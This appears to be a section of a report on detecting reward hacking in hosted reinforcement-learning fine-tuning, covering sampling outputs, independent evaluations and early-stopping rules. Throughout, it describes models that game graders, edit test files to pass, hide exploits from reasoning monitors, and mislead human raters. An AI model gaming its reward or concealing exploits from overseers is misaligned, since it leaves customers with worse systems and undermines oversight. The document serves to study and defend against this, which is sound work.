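Readers shouldn't see the scores, because someone who knows that a response scored 0.9 will tend to look for reasons to justify that score. Fireworks shows the score in the same table as the response, so it is better to export the responses and delete the score column before anyone reads them. The responses should also be shuffled, because readers who know that the first 20 are the ones the grader scored highest will roughly know their scores.

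### How many responses to read

If a share p of responses contains an exploit, a random response is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent responses are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the exploit at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Solving for n gives the number of responses needed for a 95% chance, ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Share of responses with the exploit | Chance with 10 read | With 50 | With 100 | Needed for 95% |
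|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 299 |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% | 149 |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% | 59 |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | Over 99% | 29 |

The same formula gives an upper limit when readers find no bad responses. If 100 random responses are all clean, the largest share of bad responses that would still produce this result 5% of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. For other sample sizes, 3 ÷ n is a good approximation. A carrier with 10,000 complaints a month could therefore still be sending up to about 300 bad replies.

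Fireworks AI advises customers to inspect five to ten random responses every few epochs. A sample of that size has only a 10% to 18% chance of including an exploit that appears in 2% of responses, though even five responses have a 97% chance of including one that appears in half of them.

Exploits tend to spread, so small checks may be enough if they are frequent. In the earlier example, the odds of the category trick double at every step. At step 4, the model uses the trick in 1.6% of its responses, and the carrier would have to read 189 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it. At step 10, it would have to read only five. Waiting until then means six more steps of training, a little over an hour at the pace of OpenAI's sample log, but saves several hours of reading. The large random sample is most useful just before deployment, because an exploit that is still rare could otherwise be deployed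 with the model.

The arithmetic assumes that the responses are independent. Sixteen responses to one complaint are not, because an exploit that suits that complaint may appear in most of them and nowhere else. It's better to read one response to each of many prompts, but a small validation set limits how many are available. With the 20 or so validation responses in OpenAI's sample log, the chance of seeing an exploit that occurs in 2% of responses is only about 33%.

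The reader must also recognise the exploit when it appears. If a reader notices only half the cases, an exploit in 2% of responses is as hard to find as one in 1% would otherwise be, so the carrier needs 299 responses instead of 149. A hundred responses with no reported problems would then put the upper limit on the exploit's rate at about 6%. If the reader never recognises the exploit, reading more responses won't help.

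### How often readers notice

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) is the most direct test of comparing transcripts side by side, with models as the readers. It used 517 human-verified transcripts of coding work, covering 54 kinds of exploit. When the models judged each transcript alone, GPT-5.2 had the highest detection rate, at 45%. Its rate rose to 63% when it looked for the odd ones out in a group of transcripts. The gain depended on the size of the group and how many of its transcripts were clean.

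Models also had much more trouble with exploits that they could recognise only by understanding the task than with those that left signs in the code. That's a bad sign for a task like the carrier's, where a reader has to know the compensation policy to see what is wrong. The transcripts were synthetic, however, and GPT-5.2 is no longer among the strongest models, so the figures may not hold for current models. But in an earlier study, *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found a model judge highly effective at spotting unambiguous exploits in programming tasks.

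A monitor can catch much more exploitation when it can read the model's reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger OpenAI model that had learned two ways to make coding tests pass without doing the work. GPT-4o caught 95% of the cases when it could read the model's reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. OpenAI and Microsoft give customers token counts for the reasoning but not its text, so those customers have to monitor without it.

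Innocent-looking reasoning is weak evidence that a model isn't exploiting the grader, though. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) trained models in six environments with a built-in exploit. The models learned to use the exploit on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Customers should avoid penalizing suspicious reasoning in the grader. When Baker and colleagues tried something similar, heavy training taught the model to keep exploiting the tests without mentioning it.

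There is less evidence on human readers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, then asked four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the replies, failed. A hosted customer has similarly limited access to the model but knows much more about its training, having written the grader and chosen the prompts.

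### Persuasive answers, expensive experts and shared blind spots

People who read a model's outputs make mistakes, and training the model can make those mistakes more frequent. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct. Training the model on human preferences made its answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18 points on programming problems.

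This objection is serious for casual reading, but it applies less to a reader who can check facts, as the customer usually can. The carrier can give its handlers the compensation policy, the parcel's tracking record and the correct category, and ask them to confirm each promise in the reply. For code, the reader should run the program on a few new inputs. These checks take longer per response, but a reader who relies on a quick impression can easily accept a persuasive wrong answer.

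The time and money needed to read the outputs depend on the task. The set described above holds at most 160 responses from the latest checkpoint. A claims handler who spent two minutes on each would finish in about five and a half hours. A specialist who needed ten minutes for each and charged $200 an hour would cost about $5,300. In that case, it makes sense for a non-specialist to go through the responses first and pick out blank answers, repeated stock phrases and lists of every option. The specialist can then concentrate on the highest-scoring responses and a smaller random sample. Specialists could also score the responses as they read, which would provide an independent evaluation.

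Having a model read the responses would cost even less, and it could get through all 96,000, but it may share the grader's blind spots. Several of the judges that Zhao and colleagues tested accepted openers that no person would mistake for an answer. If the grader is GPT-4o, a second copy of GPT-4o with a similar prompt will probably make the same mistakes. Using a stronger model from another developer should help, and so should changing the question. The carrier could show that model 20 responses from the base model and 20 from the latest checkpoint, and ask what has changed rather than whether each response is good. A claims handler can then look at a few examples to decide whether a change is an exploit.

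The carrier can measure how reliable its readers are, whether people or models, by mixing ten known bad responses into the ones they review. Some should be crude, and some should be fluent replies that misstate the policy. A reader who finds only six of the ten will probably miss real exploits too, and the carrier can allow for that when it decides how many responses to read.

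## The case for an independent evaluation

A claims handler may notice that every reply ends with the same empty sentence and still not know whether the replies are worse than they were before training. Exploitation raises the reward without raising quality, so finding out requires a second measure of quality that doesn't depend on the grader.

Reading the outputs gives a rough idea of how much quality has changed. An independent evaluation measures the change, with a margin of error. It also works when nobody knows what the exploit looks like. If the model finds a trick that the stress test didn't cover and readers miss, the evaluation will still show that its replies state the wrong compensation as often as before.

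The carrier's category trick showed that new prompts alone don't make an evaluation independent. In *The Fine-Tune That Overfit to Your Eval Rubric*, Pan imagines a team whose model's score rises from 71 to 87 on the rubric that supplied its training reward, while the team's support backlog stays the same.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a project on answering questions from documents that contradict one another, describes a similar problem with a component trained to choose among candidate answers. The training labels and the evaluation both counted an answer as correct if it contained the right name, much like the carrier's string check. The component learned to choose long answers that listed several names. Under a stricter rule, the score of one version of the system fell from 48.9 to 19.2, while the scores of competing systems moved by only a few points.

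### Four kinds of independent measure

The costs below are for comparing two models on 200 complaints, which means marking 400 replies.

| Measure | Cost | Errors it may share with the training grader |
|---|---|---|
| Blind expert scoring | About 13 hours at two minutes a reply; about $13,000 for a specialist who needs ten minutes and charges $200 an hour | A weakness for fluent, confident replies |
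| Model grader from another family, with another rubric | Probably a few dollars | The same weakness, plus blind spots common to most language models |
| Executable or factual check | Perhaps a day of programming, then almost nothing | Mistakes in the rule or the reference answers, if both use them |
| Results in use | Weeks of waiting, and some badly served customers | Few, although a reply can fool customers too |

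In blind scoring, the experts don't know which model wrote a reply or what reward it got. Even then, their scores are not a perfect standard. In *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026), two human raters' scores correlated at 0.61 with each other, and at 0.69 and 0.64 with a model judge's scores. The carrier should write down what counts as a pass before anyone starts, and have two handlers score some of the same replies to see how often they agree.

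A model grader is the cheapest option to set up. According to Google's advice on auditing such graders, as summarised in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), they can favour long answers, give too much weight to grammar and formatting, and score responses from related models more highly. That last bias is the reason to choose a grader from another model family. *MEMENTO* (2026), a project that trains agents to work through long texts, saw frequent exploitation of its training judge in early experiments. It then deliberately used a different judge for evaluation, but both judges came from the Qwen family.

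Changing the rubric also matters. In Scale AI's *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, even when a strong judge had supplied the rewards, judges using the training rubric preferred the trained model, while judges with no rubric preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A second judge with the same rubric would still have reported an improvement. Pan suggests having someone else write the evaluation rubric and including criteria that the training grader never uses. The carrier could keep two criteria out of the training grader: the reply names exactly one category, and it promises nothing the policy doesn't allow.

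A factual check avoids matters of taste. The carrier's records show what compensation each customer was due, so a short program could compare that amount with the amount in the reply. Ingratiating wording wouldn't affect the result. However, the check covers only part of the task and would pass a rude reply with the right amount.

Measuring results in use takes a lot of traffic. If customers reopen 10% of complaints, the carrier would need to send about 3,800 complaints to each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12%. The two samples together would take roughly three weeks of its traffic. It should assign complaints at random so that a strike at a depot, for example, affects both models equally.

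Using model graders to flag bad replies in live traffic is faster, but most of the flags can be false alarms. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Russell (2026) reports that only 0.6% of flags were correct at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and students. The team then required repeated runs of a judge to agree, chose a judge model for each evaluator and softened the rubrics. The share of correct flags rose to 49%, and the evaluators still caught every case in a test set of egregious failures. That result provides little evidence about how well they catch mild failures, which include many exploits.

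### Comparing the models on the same prompts

The carrier could run the comparison as follows:

1. Before training, set aside 200 complaints that appear in neither the training set nor the validation set. Fix the marking instructions and decide how to treat replies that get no score.
2. Find the best prompt for the base model. Microsoft recommends this before any fine-tuning, and without it the tuned model may win only because the base model had a poor prompt.
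3. Generate one reply to each complaint from the base model and from each candidate, with the same settings.
4. Score every reply with the training grader.
5. Shuffle the replies, hide their origin and score them with the independent measure. The same handler should mark all the replies to a given complaint, so that a strict handler is equally strict with every model.
6. For each measure, subtract the base model's score on each complaint from the candidate's, and average the differences.

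The last step compares changes in the reward and the expert pass rate because their levels mean little. A reward of 0.82 beside an expert pass rate of 60% might show only that the experts are stricter. *Reading Between the Chapters* (2026) collected four sets of scores for 191 answers. One of its scorers ranked the answers much as a panel did, with a rank correlation of 0.60, but the scorer and the panel had an agreement of only 0.24 on a kappa scale for the actual scores. The paper attributes such gaps to scorers who rank answers similarly but give higher marks throughout.

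*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found a similar shift between two model judges. The second judge was more lenient on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but measured accuracy fell substantially with both after two of the training methods. One of these methods, FactGRPO, had a reward that rose when the model added true but irrelevant claims.

*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, turns the comparison of changes into a formula:

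gap = (change in reward) − α × (change in true quality)

Both changes are measured from the start of training. The constant α is how many points the reward normally changes for each one-point change in true quality, estimated over the first tenth of the run. A growing gap means the model is gaining reward faster than quality. The formula assumes that exploitation hasn't begun in that first tenth, and it needs a measure of true quality throughout the run, which most hosted customers won't have. They can still compare the two changes.

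### A worked example with 200 prompts

Suppose the carrier follows these steps and the average reward rises from 0.55 to 0.82. The handlers pass 122 of the base model's replies and 120 of the tuned model's:

| | Tuned model passes | Tuned model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model passes | 100 | 22 | 122 |
| Base model fails | 20 | 58 | 78 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Training has made 20 answers newly right and 22 newly wrong, a change of (20 − 22) ÷ 200, or −1 percentage point. The other 158 complaints have the same result for both models and contribute nothing to the change. If b is the number newly right, c the number newly wrong and n the number of prompts, the standard error is

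√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

Here the standard error is √(42 − 0.02) ÷ 200, or 3.2 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about −7 to +5 points. If the carrier had used a different 200 complaints for each model, the interval would have been about 50% wider, from −11 to +9, because one model might have received easier complaints.

The result makes a gain of much more than 5 points unlikely. If the pass rate had risen by 27 points, as the reward did, the newly right answers would have outnumbered the newly wrong ones by 54. The carrier therefore has good evidence that most of the rise in reward wasn't matched by better answers for its customers.

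The carrier can't conclude that quality stayed the same. At 10,000 complaints a month, the interval runs from about 700 fewer acceptable replies to 500 more. The result doesn't prove exploitation either. The grader might be rewarding a real improvement that doesn't show up in the pass rate, such as replies that have gone from terrible to poor. The carrier should look first at the 22 newly wrong answers. If most of them gained reward, the grader is rewarding something the handlers reject, and comparing them with the old replies should help identify it.

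The handlers' mistakes also affect the counts. If they marked 12% of replies wrongly at random, two equally good replies would get different marks about 21% of the time. The marks here differ just as often, so all 42 changes could be marking errors. A 12% error rate would also shrink a real gain of 4 points to about 3.

The interval doesn't account for the choice of judge either. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), one model led another by 0.10 over 30 cases, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.19. When a stronger judge marked the same responses, the lead became −0.02, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.08. A customer who relies on a model grader should repeat the comparison with a second grader before acting on a narrow result.

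### How many prompts are enough

The number of prompts the carrier needs depends on D, the share of prompts on which the two models get different results (21% in the example). For a margin of error of ±m, it needs about 1.96² × D ÷ m² prompts. For an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size d, it needs about 7.85 × (D − d²) ÷ d² prompts.

| Size of margin or change | Prompts for that margin | Prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the change |
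|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 80 | 160 |
| 5 points | 320 | 650 |
| 3 points | 900 | 1,820 |
| 2 points | 2,020 | 4,110 |

With 200 prompts, the carrier has an 80% chance of detecting a real change only if the change is about 9 points or more. Two hundred prompts are enough to expose a large rise in reward without a matching improvement in the replies, but too few to decide whether a model that seems slightly better is worth deploying. To detect a 3-point change, the handlers would have to mark 1,800 replies, which would take 60 hours. A factual check could cover the same replies in minutes.

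Even a precise average can hide serious damage to one kind of prompt. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, training with a strict judge taught a model to answer "I don't know" when asked for the capitals of former states. The model refused to name 98% of the capitals it had known before training, including Rome for the Roman Empire. Neither its overall accuracy nor its refusal rate revealed the loss. The carrier should therefore also break its results down by category. With 50 complaints in each category, the margin is about 13 points, which is enough to detect a loss as large as the one in the paper but not a small one.

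### A retrieval study from November 2026

*Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (Nagori, 2026) shows how much an outside measure can reveal, and how a badly chosen one can miss the problem. Nagori trained models for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers questions from passages found by a search. Developers often evaluate such systems with reference-free judges, which have no correct answer to compare with. One popular measure, RAGAS Faithfulness, checks whether the passages support the claims in an answer.

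Nagori trained the models with GRPO and a related method, GDPO. The rewards came from proxies for these judges' criteria, not from the judges themselves. The proxies took little compute and were based on wording, such as the overlap between the answer and the passages. The models learned to copy the passages word for word, which earns credit for overlap whether or not the copied text answers the question.

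The independent measure was PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research with known answers. Nagori counted an answer only if the model stated it itself. The base model scored 0.51, and the models trained with the pipeline's own trainer averaged 0.21. A reference-free judge would have rated the copied text as highly faithful.

A response with no answer of its own also counts as a failure, so the low score doesn't mean that the trained models answered the other 79% of questions wrongly. When a model stated its answer before copying, the answer was still there, and the reader only had to get through unwanted text. Accuracy fell when the copied text replaced the answer. Across 12 retrained models, more copying went with lower accuracy. The correlation was −0.74, though with so few models the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.92 to −0.29. Another trick, repeating the question inside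 a tag, didn't lower accuracy.

RAGAS Faithfulness also gave no score to 28% to 41% of the answers from models that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the base model's answers to the same questions. Leaving out unscored answers can reverse a comparison. Suppose a tuned model averages 0.90 on the 65% of its answers that get a score, and the base model averages 0.80 on 95% of its answers. The tuned model looks better, but if unscored answers count as zero, its average falls to 0.59 and the base model's to 0.76.

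That choice also affected a result in *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026), where one change to an agent's memory lowered scores by 5 to 8 points when unscored items counted as failures, but not when they were left out. Customers should report the number of unscored answers for each model and calculate the result both ways. If an answer is unscored because the judge timed out, they can run the judge again. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) set a rule for this in advance. Its researchers stored every judge's prompt and collected missing votes the next day, without generating new answers.

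Nagori also tested two ways of reducing the gaming, a cleaning step and a capped penalty on formatting. The 2×2 factorial experiment covered all four combinations (neither, each alone, and both). Each combination used the same six random seeds, so a lucky seed couldn't explain a difference between them. With cleaning alone, the copy rate was 0.27, and adding the penalty raised it to 0.99.

A customer who added that penalty and then checked only the formatting would have thought it worked. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports other defences that backfired in the same kind of task. A penalty on copying made the model decline most questions. A KL penalty kept copying at the base model's level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and emptier. Every standard method tested in the paper raised the reward, yet two judges that compared whole answers preferred none of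 the resulting models to the base model. A customer who changes a grader to block an exploit should therefore repeat the whole evaluation, not just count how often the old exploit occurs.

The copying appeared in three model families and on a general-knowledge benchmark. It appeared every time on papers published after the models' training data ended, so the models weren't reciting memorised text. But it depended on rewards that give credit for overlap with the source text, and a customer's grader may not give that credit.

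### When the second measure shares the first one's flaws

RAGAS Faithfulness was a different measure from the one Nagori trained on, but it would still have given the copying a high score. An evaluation built on the same idea as the training grader may not be independent in practice.

Model graders are especially open to this objection, because they make many of the same mistakes. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three judges from other laboratories also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. The two models trained with a majority vote of five judges lost 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they knew. Scale AI found that its weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes in the model's favour as its strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions.

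Model judges also share preferences. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that Meta's researchers found model judges preferred AI-written sections of scientific papers to the experts' originals in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. The originals may not always have been better, but a grader with that preference could mislead a customer whose experts write plainly.

More reassuringly, *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) found no robust evidence that judges broadly miss errors in their own model's answers. It altered source passages so that models would give wrong answers, then had judges check those answers against the original passages. However, the errors came from altered sources, not from training against a judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that when models train on their own verdicts without reference answers, those verdicts fail to track correctness.

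Giving a judge better information may help more than switching to another brand of judge. In one experiment in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, a model trained on a judge's verdicts barely improved, from 65.3 to 65.5 on a 100-point scale. When the same judge could see the reference answers, the trained model reached 72.6. The carrier can do the same by giving its evaluation grader the correct category and the compensation due.

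A shared flaw also matters less when it is constant. If the handlers are too generous to both models by the same amount, the error cancels when the carrier subtracts one pass rate from the other. The damaging flaws grow as the exploit spreads. The carrier can look for them by running its stress-test answers, and a few replies whose reward rose sharply in training, through the evaluation grader. If that grader also gives high scores to the lists of four categories, it can't serve as the second measure.

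### When the evaluation wears out

An evaluation is most trustworthy the first time a customer uses it. Suppose the carrier trains ten equally good candidates, and any two of them get different results on 21% of the 200 complaints. The highest scorer will beat the average by about 3.5 points through luck. If the carrier deploys that candidate and reports its score, it will report an improvement that doesn't exist. Using the evaluation to pick a checkpoint has the same effect on a smaller scale.

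The set also becomes less useful as a test when the carrier learns from it. Suppose a handler notices that the model fails on complaints about customs charges, somebody adds a rule about customs to the training grader, and the next model does better on those complaints. That may be a real improvement, but the 200 complaints no longer represent problems the carrier hasn't seen. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues more strictly, about public leaderboards, that a model judge's score is valid only for the round of testing, the human reference set and the class of systems for which somebody has verified the judge's independence.

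The remedy is to keep a second set of prompts that nobody uses until the final decision. The carrier can easily draw 200 fresh complaints for each release, and it doesn't have to pay the handlers to mark them until it has settled on a model. The choice is harder for a customer with only 300 examples, since holding back 100 would use up a third of its data and still leave a margin of error of about 9 points.

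## The case for stopping early and choosing checkpoints

A customer who evaluates the model during training can use the results to decide when to stop and which checkpoint to keep. The same evaluation run after training can show that the model got worse, but by then the customer has paid for the whole job.

Customers can repair the grader flaws they find, but a model that trains long enough will probably exploit one they missed. Limiting training can protect against these undiscovered flaws, and it makes the job cheaper. The model also tends to learn something useful before exploitation takes over, and an early enough checkpoint keeps that improvement without the damage. Researchers use the term "overoptimization" for the later phase, when the reward is still rising but true quality has stopped improving.

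### The 2022 formulas

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gave this pattern its standard mathematical form. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for true quality. They used this "gold" model to label the better response in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. When they optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, the gold model's score for its responses rose and then fell.

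They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score, R, followed one formula for best-of-n sampling (the selection method used earlier to probe a grader) and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, a is the benefit of optimising and b is the damage from the reward model's flaws. The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b ln d − b, which is zero when ln d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

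d = exp(a/b − 1)

The exponential makes the peak hard to predict. With a = 1 and b = 0.4 (invented values), the peak is at d = 4.5, or a KL divergence of about 20 nats. If b were 0.33, the peak would be at about 58 nats. A customer would have to know the grader's flaws very precisely to calculate a stopping point in advance.

The formula gives a reason to stop early when in doubt. At c times the peak distance, the gain is c(1 − ln c) times the peak gain. Stopping at half the peak distance keeps 85% of the possible gain, while going twice as far as the peak keeps only 61%. At about 2.7 times the peak distance, no gain remains. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so the distance d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A customer who can't see the KL divergence can apply the same reasoning to the step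 count.

Three of their other results bear on hosted training:

- Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality peaked later and higher.
- Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger one didn't overoptimize sooner.
- A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It gave no better quality at a given divergence, although the researchers warned that this could depend on their settings.

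If the last result holds in other settings, SageMaker's optional KL penalty is another way to train less and wouldn't make the grader any safer to train against.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less certain and probably fails near d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope. The experiment also left out any difference between the gold model's preferences and what people actually want.

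Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how much optimisation a reward model can support. The best attainable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K passes about ln M, further optimisation does not improve true quality and may reduce it. By this rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 40%.

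Aouad and colleagues tested the rule on best-of-n and on a reweighting of sampled responses, not on reinforcement learning. A customer who writes a grading prompt also has no value of M to put into the formula. Even so, the right amount of training depends on the grader, so a number of steps that was safe with one grader may be too many with another.

### Rubric and code graders since 2025

Hosted customers mostly grade with rubrics and code, and quality can rise and then fall during training with these graders too. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading the answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded answers to a separate set of questions.

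In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, Claude's score for the model's answers peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and had fallen to about 28% by step 600, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. In the science run, Claude's score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and then fell by 21.5 points.

Yang and colleagues tried to slow this decline by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them. In the science run, the decline after the peak shrank to between 16 and 18 points, and the final score was about 53%. Stopping the ordinary run near step 200 would have given a much higher score.

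The best time to stop depends heavily on the strength of the grader. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a model trained with a weak judge reached its best score on HealthBench, an outside medical test, at step 200, and had lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. With a strong judge, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint. In all four of the paper's main runs, the training reward was highest at or next to the final checkpoint, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop.

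Results with code graders vary more. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles to solve in code and let them edit the file that tested their answers. Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to exploit this access. The rest got better at the puzzles, so stopping them early would not have helped.

The researchers then took the models that hadn't cheated and, before more reinforcement learning, trained them on about 15,600 worked solutions, 1.2% of which cheated. Several of these models began exploiting the tests within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their ability to solve the puzzles declined. The cheating solutions came from o4-mini, the model that OpenAI's customers fine-tune, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. A customer who trains o4-mini on a task with editable tests shouldn't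 count on it training for long before it starts to cheat.

A stopping step that worked once may not work again, even with the same grader. Deng and colleagues used five runs to predict when exploitation would take over in five more runs of the same recipe, and the predicted median was off by 23.5% on average. Presenting easy problems before hard ones made exploitation take over sooner, as did sampling more responses per prompt. With a better ordering of the same problems, training ran almost twice as long before exploitation took over.

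### A theoretical stopping rule

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric explanation for why quality would rise and then fall, instead of just rising more slowly. It describes a model's behaviour by how often the model takes each action in each situation. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible behaviours form a solid shape with flat faces. The grader's reward increases steadily in one direction through the shape, and true quality in another. The angle between the two directions, θ, measures how wrong the grader is.

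At first, training moves the point straight in the reward's direction. If θ is less than 90°, true quality rises too. Eventually the point hits a face of the shape, so it slides along that face in whatever direction still raises the reward. That direction may lower true quality.

The stopping rule follows from a worst case. Suppose training is now moving at an angle φ to the reward's direction. True quality could lie up to θ further away, on the other side, so the movement might be at an angle of φ + θ to it. Once φ + θ exceeds 90°, quality could be falling. This is the same as cos φ < sin θ, and cos φ is the reward gained per unit of change in behaviour, as a share of the most that any direction could give. The rule is therefore to stop when

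reward gained ÷ change in behaviour < sin θ × (the largest possible rate)

If the grader is wrong by an angle θ of at most 30°, training should stop when the rate falls to half its maximum. If θ is at most 10°, training can continue until the rate falls to 17% of its maximum. Waiting for the reward to level off completely amounts to assuming that θ is close to zero, meaning the grader is almost perfect.

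The guarantee holds only if the customer's value for θ is at least as large as the real angle. If it is too small, the model can end up as badly off as it would with no stopping rule. The proof that this is the best place to stop in the worst case also assumes diminishing returns, meaning that the reward gained per unit of change keeps falling. If returns don't diminish, the rule still prevents a decline but may stop at a poor point.

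Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial problems, such as moving around a grid. True quality rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, and the rule prevented the fall every time. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem.

The parcel carrier couldn't use the rule as written, because its model has too many possible replies for anyone to measure changes in behaviour this way and the carrier doesn't know the angle θ. It could estimate θ by having experts mark a sample of replies, but the sample would need to include the exploit. If nobody has yet seen a reply that lists all four categories, the grader will look more accurate than it is, and the carrier will train for too long. An independent score during the job avoids this problem because it measures quality directly.

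### What each service keeps, and when it stops

| Service | What the customer can keep | What stops or pauses the job |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The three checkpoints with the highest validation reward, plus one from each pause | The customer, at any time |
| Microsoft | The latest checkpoint when a job pauses | The customer, after at least one step; the service, at $5,000 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Intermediate checkpoints, which customers can test | The service, when validation metrics level off; on by default |
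| Google | The last checkpoint | The end of the job |
| Fireworks AI | The last checkpoint, from which a new job can start | The customer, who can't resume a cancelled job |

Pausing a training job at OpenAI or Microsoft creates a checkpoint that the customer can use, and at Microsoft it also stops the billing, according to Muralidharan. Microsoft's $5,000 limit covers both training and grading. If the customer resumes the job after reaching that limit, Microsoft sets no further limit on the cost.

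Bedrock's automatic stop depends on the customer's own grader, which produces both the training and validation rewards. A successful exploit can therefore delay the stop until nearly every response uses the exploit.

Bedrock normally runs this validation every 10 steps, or about once per pass for small datasets. With the recommended batch of 128 prompts, a pass through the carrier's 400 complaints takes about three steps, so validation would run roughly every three steps. AWS also says that small datasets often keep improving for 6 to 12 passes and larger ones may do best with 3 to 6. By that guidance, the carrier's planned 15 passes are probably too many, even with a sound grader.

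### An example with six checkpoints

Suppose the carrier's 150-step job saves a checkpoint every 25 steps. Claims handlers grade replies to 200 unseen complaints, and the independent score is the share they pass.

| Checkpoint | Step | Validation reward | Independent score | Kept by highest reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.60 | 0.58 | No |
| 2 | 50 | 0.71 | 0.66 | No |
| 3 | 75 | 0.80 | **0.69** | No |
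| 4 | 100 | 0.88 | 0.64 | Yes |
| 5 | 125 | 0.93 | 0.52 | Yes |
| 6 | 150 | 0.95 | 0.47 | Yes |

OpenAI's rule keeps checkpoints 4, 5 and 6 and discards the best model, checkpoint 3. If the carrier tests the remaining three, it can still find checkpoint 4, which is 5 points worse than checkpoint 3. If it deploys the model with the highest reward, it gets a score of 0.47, which is lower than the score after the first 25 steps. Google's practice of deploying the last checkpoint would have the same result here.

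A plateau rule wouldn't help much, because the reward is still rising slowly at the end. The carrier can apply the theoretical rule loosely by assuming that each 25-step interval brings the same amount of change and that the first rise in reward, 0.11, is the largest possible rate. The rule would then stop the job at checkpoint 4 with an assumed error of 30°, or at checkpoint 3 with 50°. The carrier can't determine which angle is right from the reward column alone.

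Pausing at set steps solves the problem:

1. Before the job starts, choose the pause points and set aside the 200 complaints. Score the untrained model on them as checkpoint 0.
2. Pause every 25 steps. A short script can watch the step count and send the command.
3. Generate a reply to each complaint from the new checkpoint and get its independent score.
4. Resume if the score is still rising. After one drop, resume but be suspicious.
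5. After two drops in a row, stop the job and go back to the checkpoint with the best score.

Here the score falls at checkpoints 4 and 5, so the carrier stops at step 125 and returns to checkpoint 3. Stopping early also avoids the last 25 steps, which would take about five hours at the pace of OpenAI's sample log. If OpenAI had validated the model only at these checkpoints, checkpoint 3 would still be among the three with the highest reward at step 125, and would drop out of the top three only at the sixth checkpoint. With more frequent validation it could drop out sooner, so the carrier needs the separate checkpoint that each pause creates.

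The two-drop rule comes from *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a hosted training platform where 60% of the jobs that trained against a reward model eventually exploited it. The table shows how three rules performed when most of the platform's jobs were of this kind.

| Rule | Exploiting jobs it stopped | Healthy jobs it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Two drops in a row in an independent score | 99.3% | 1.5% |
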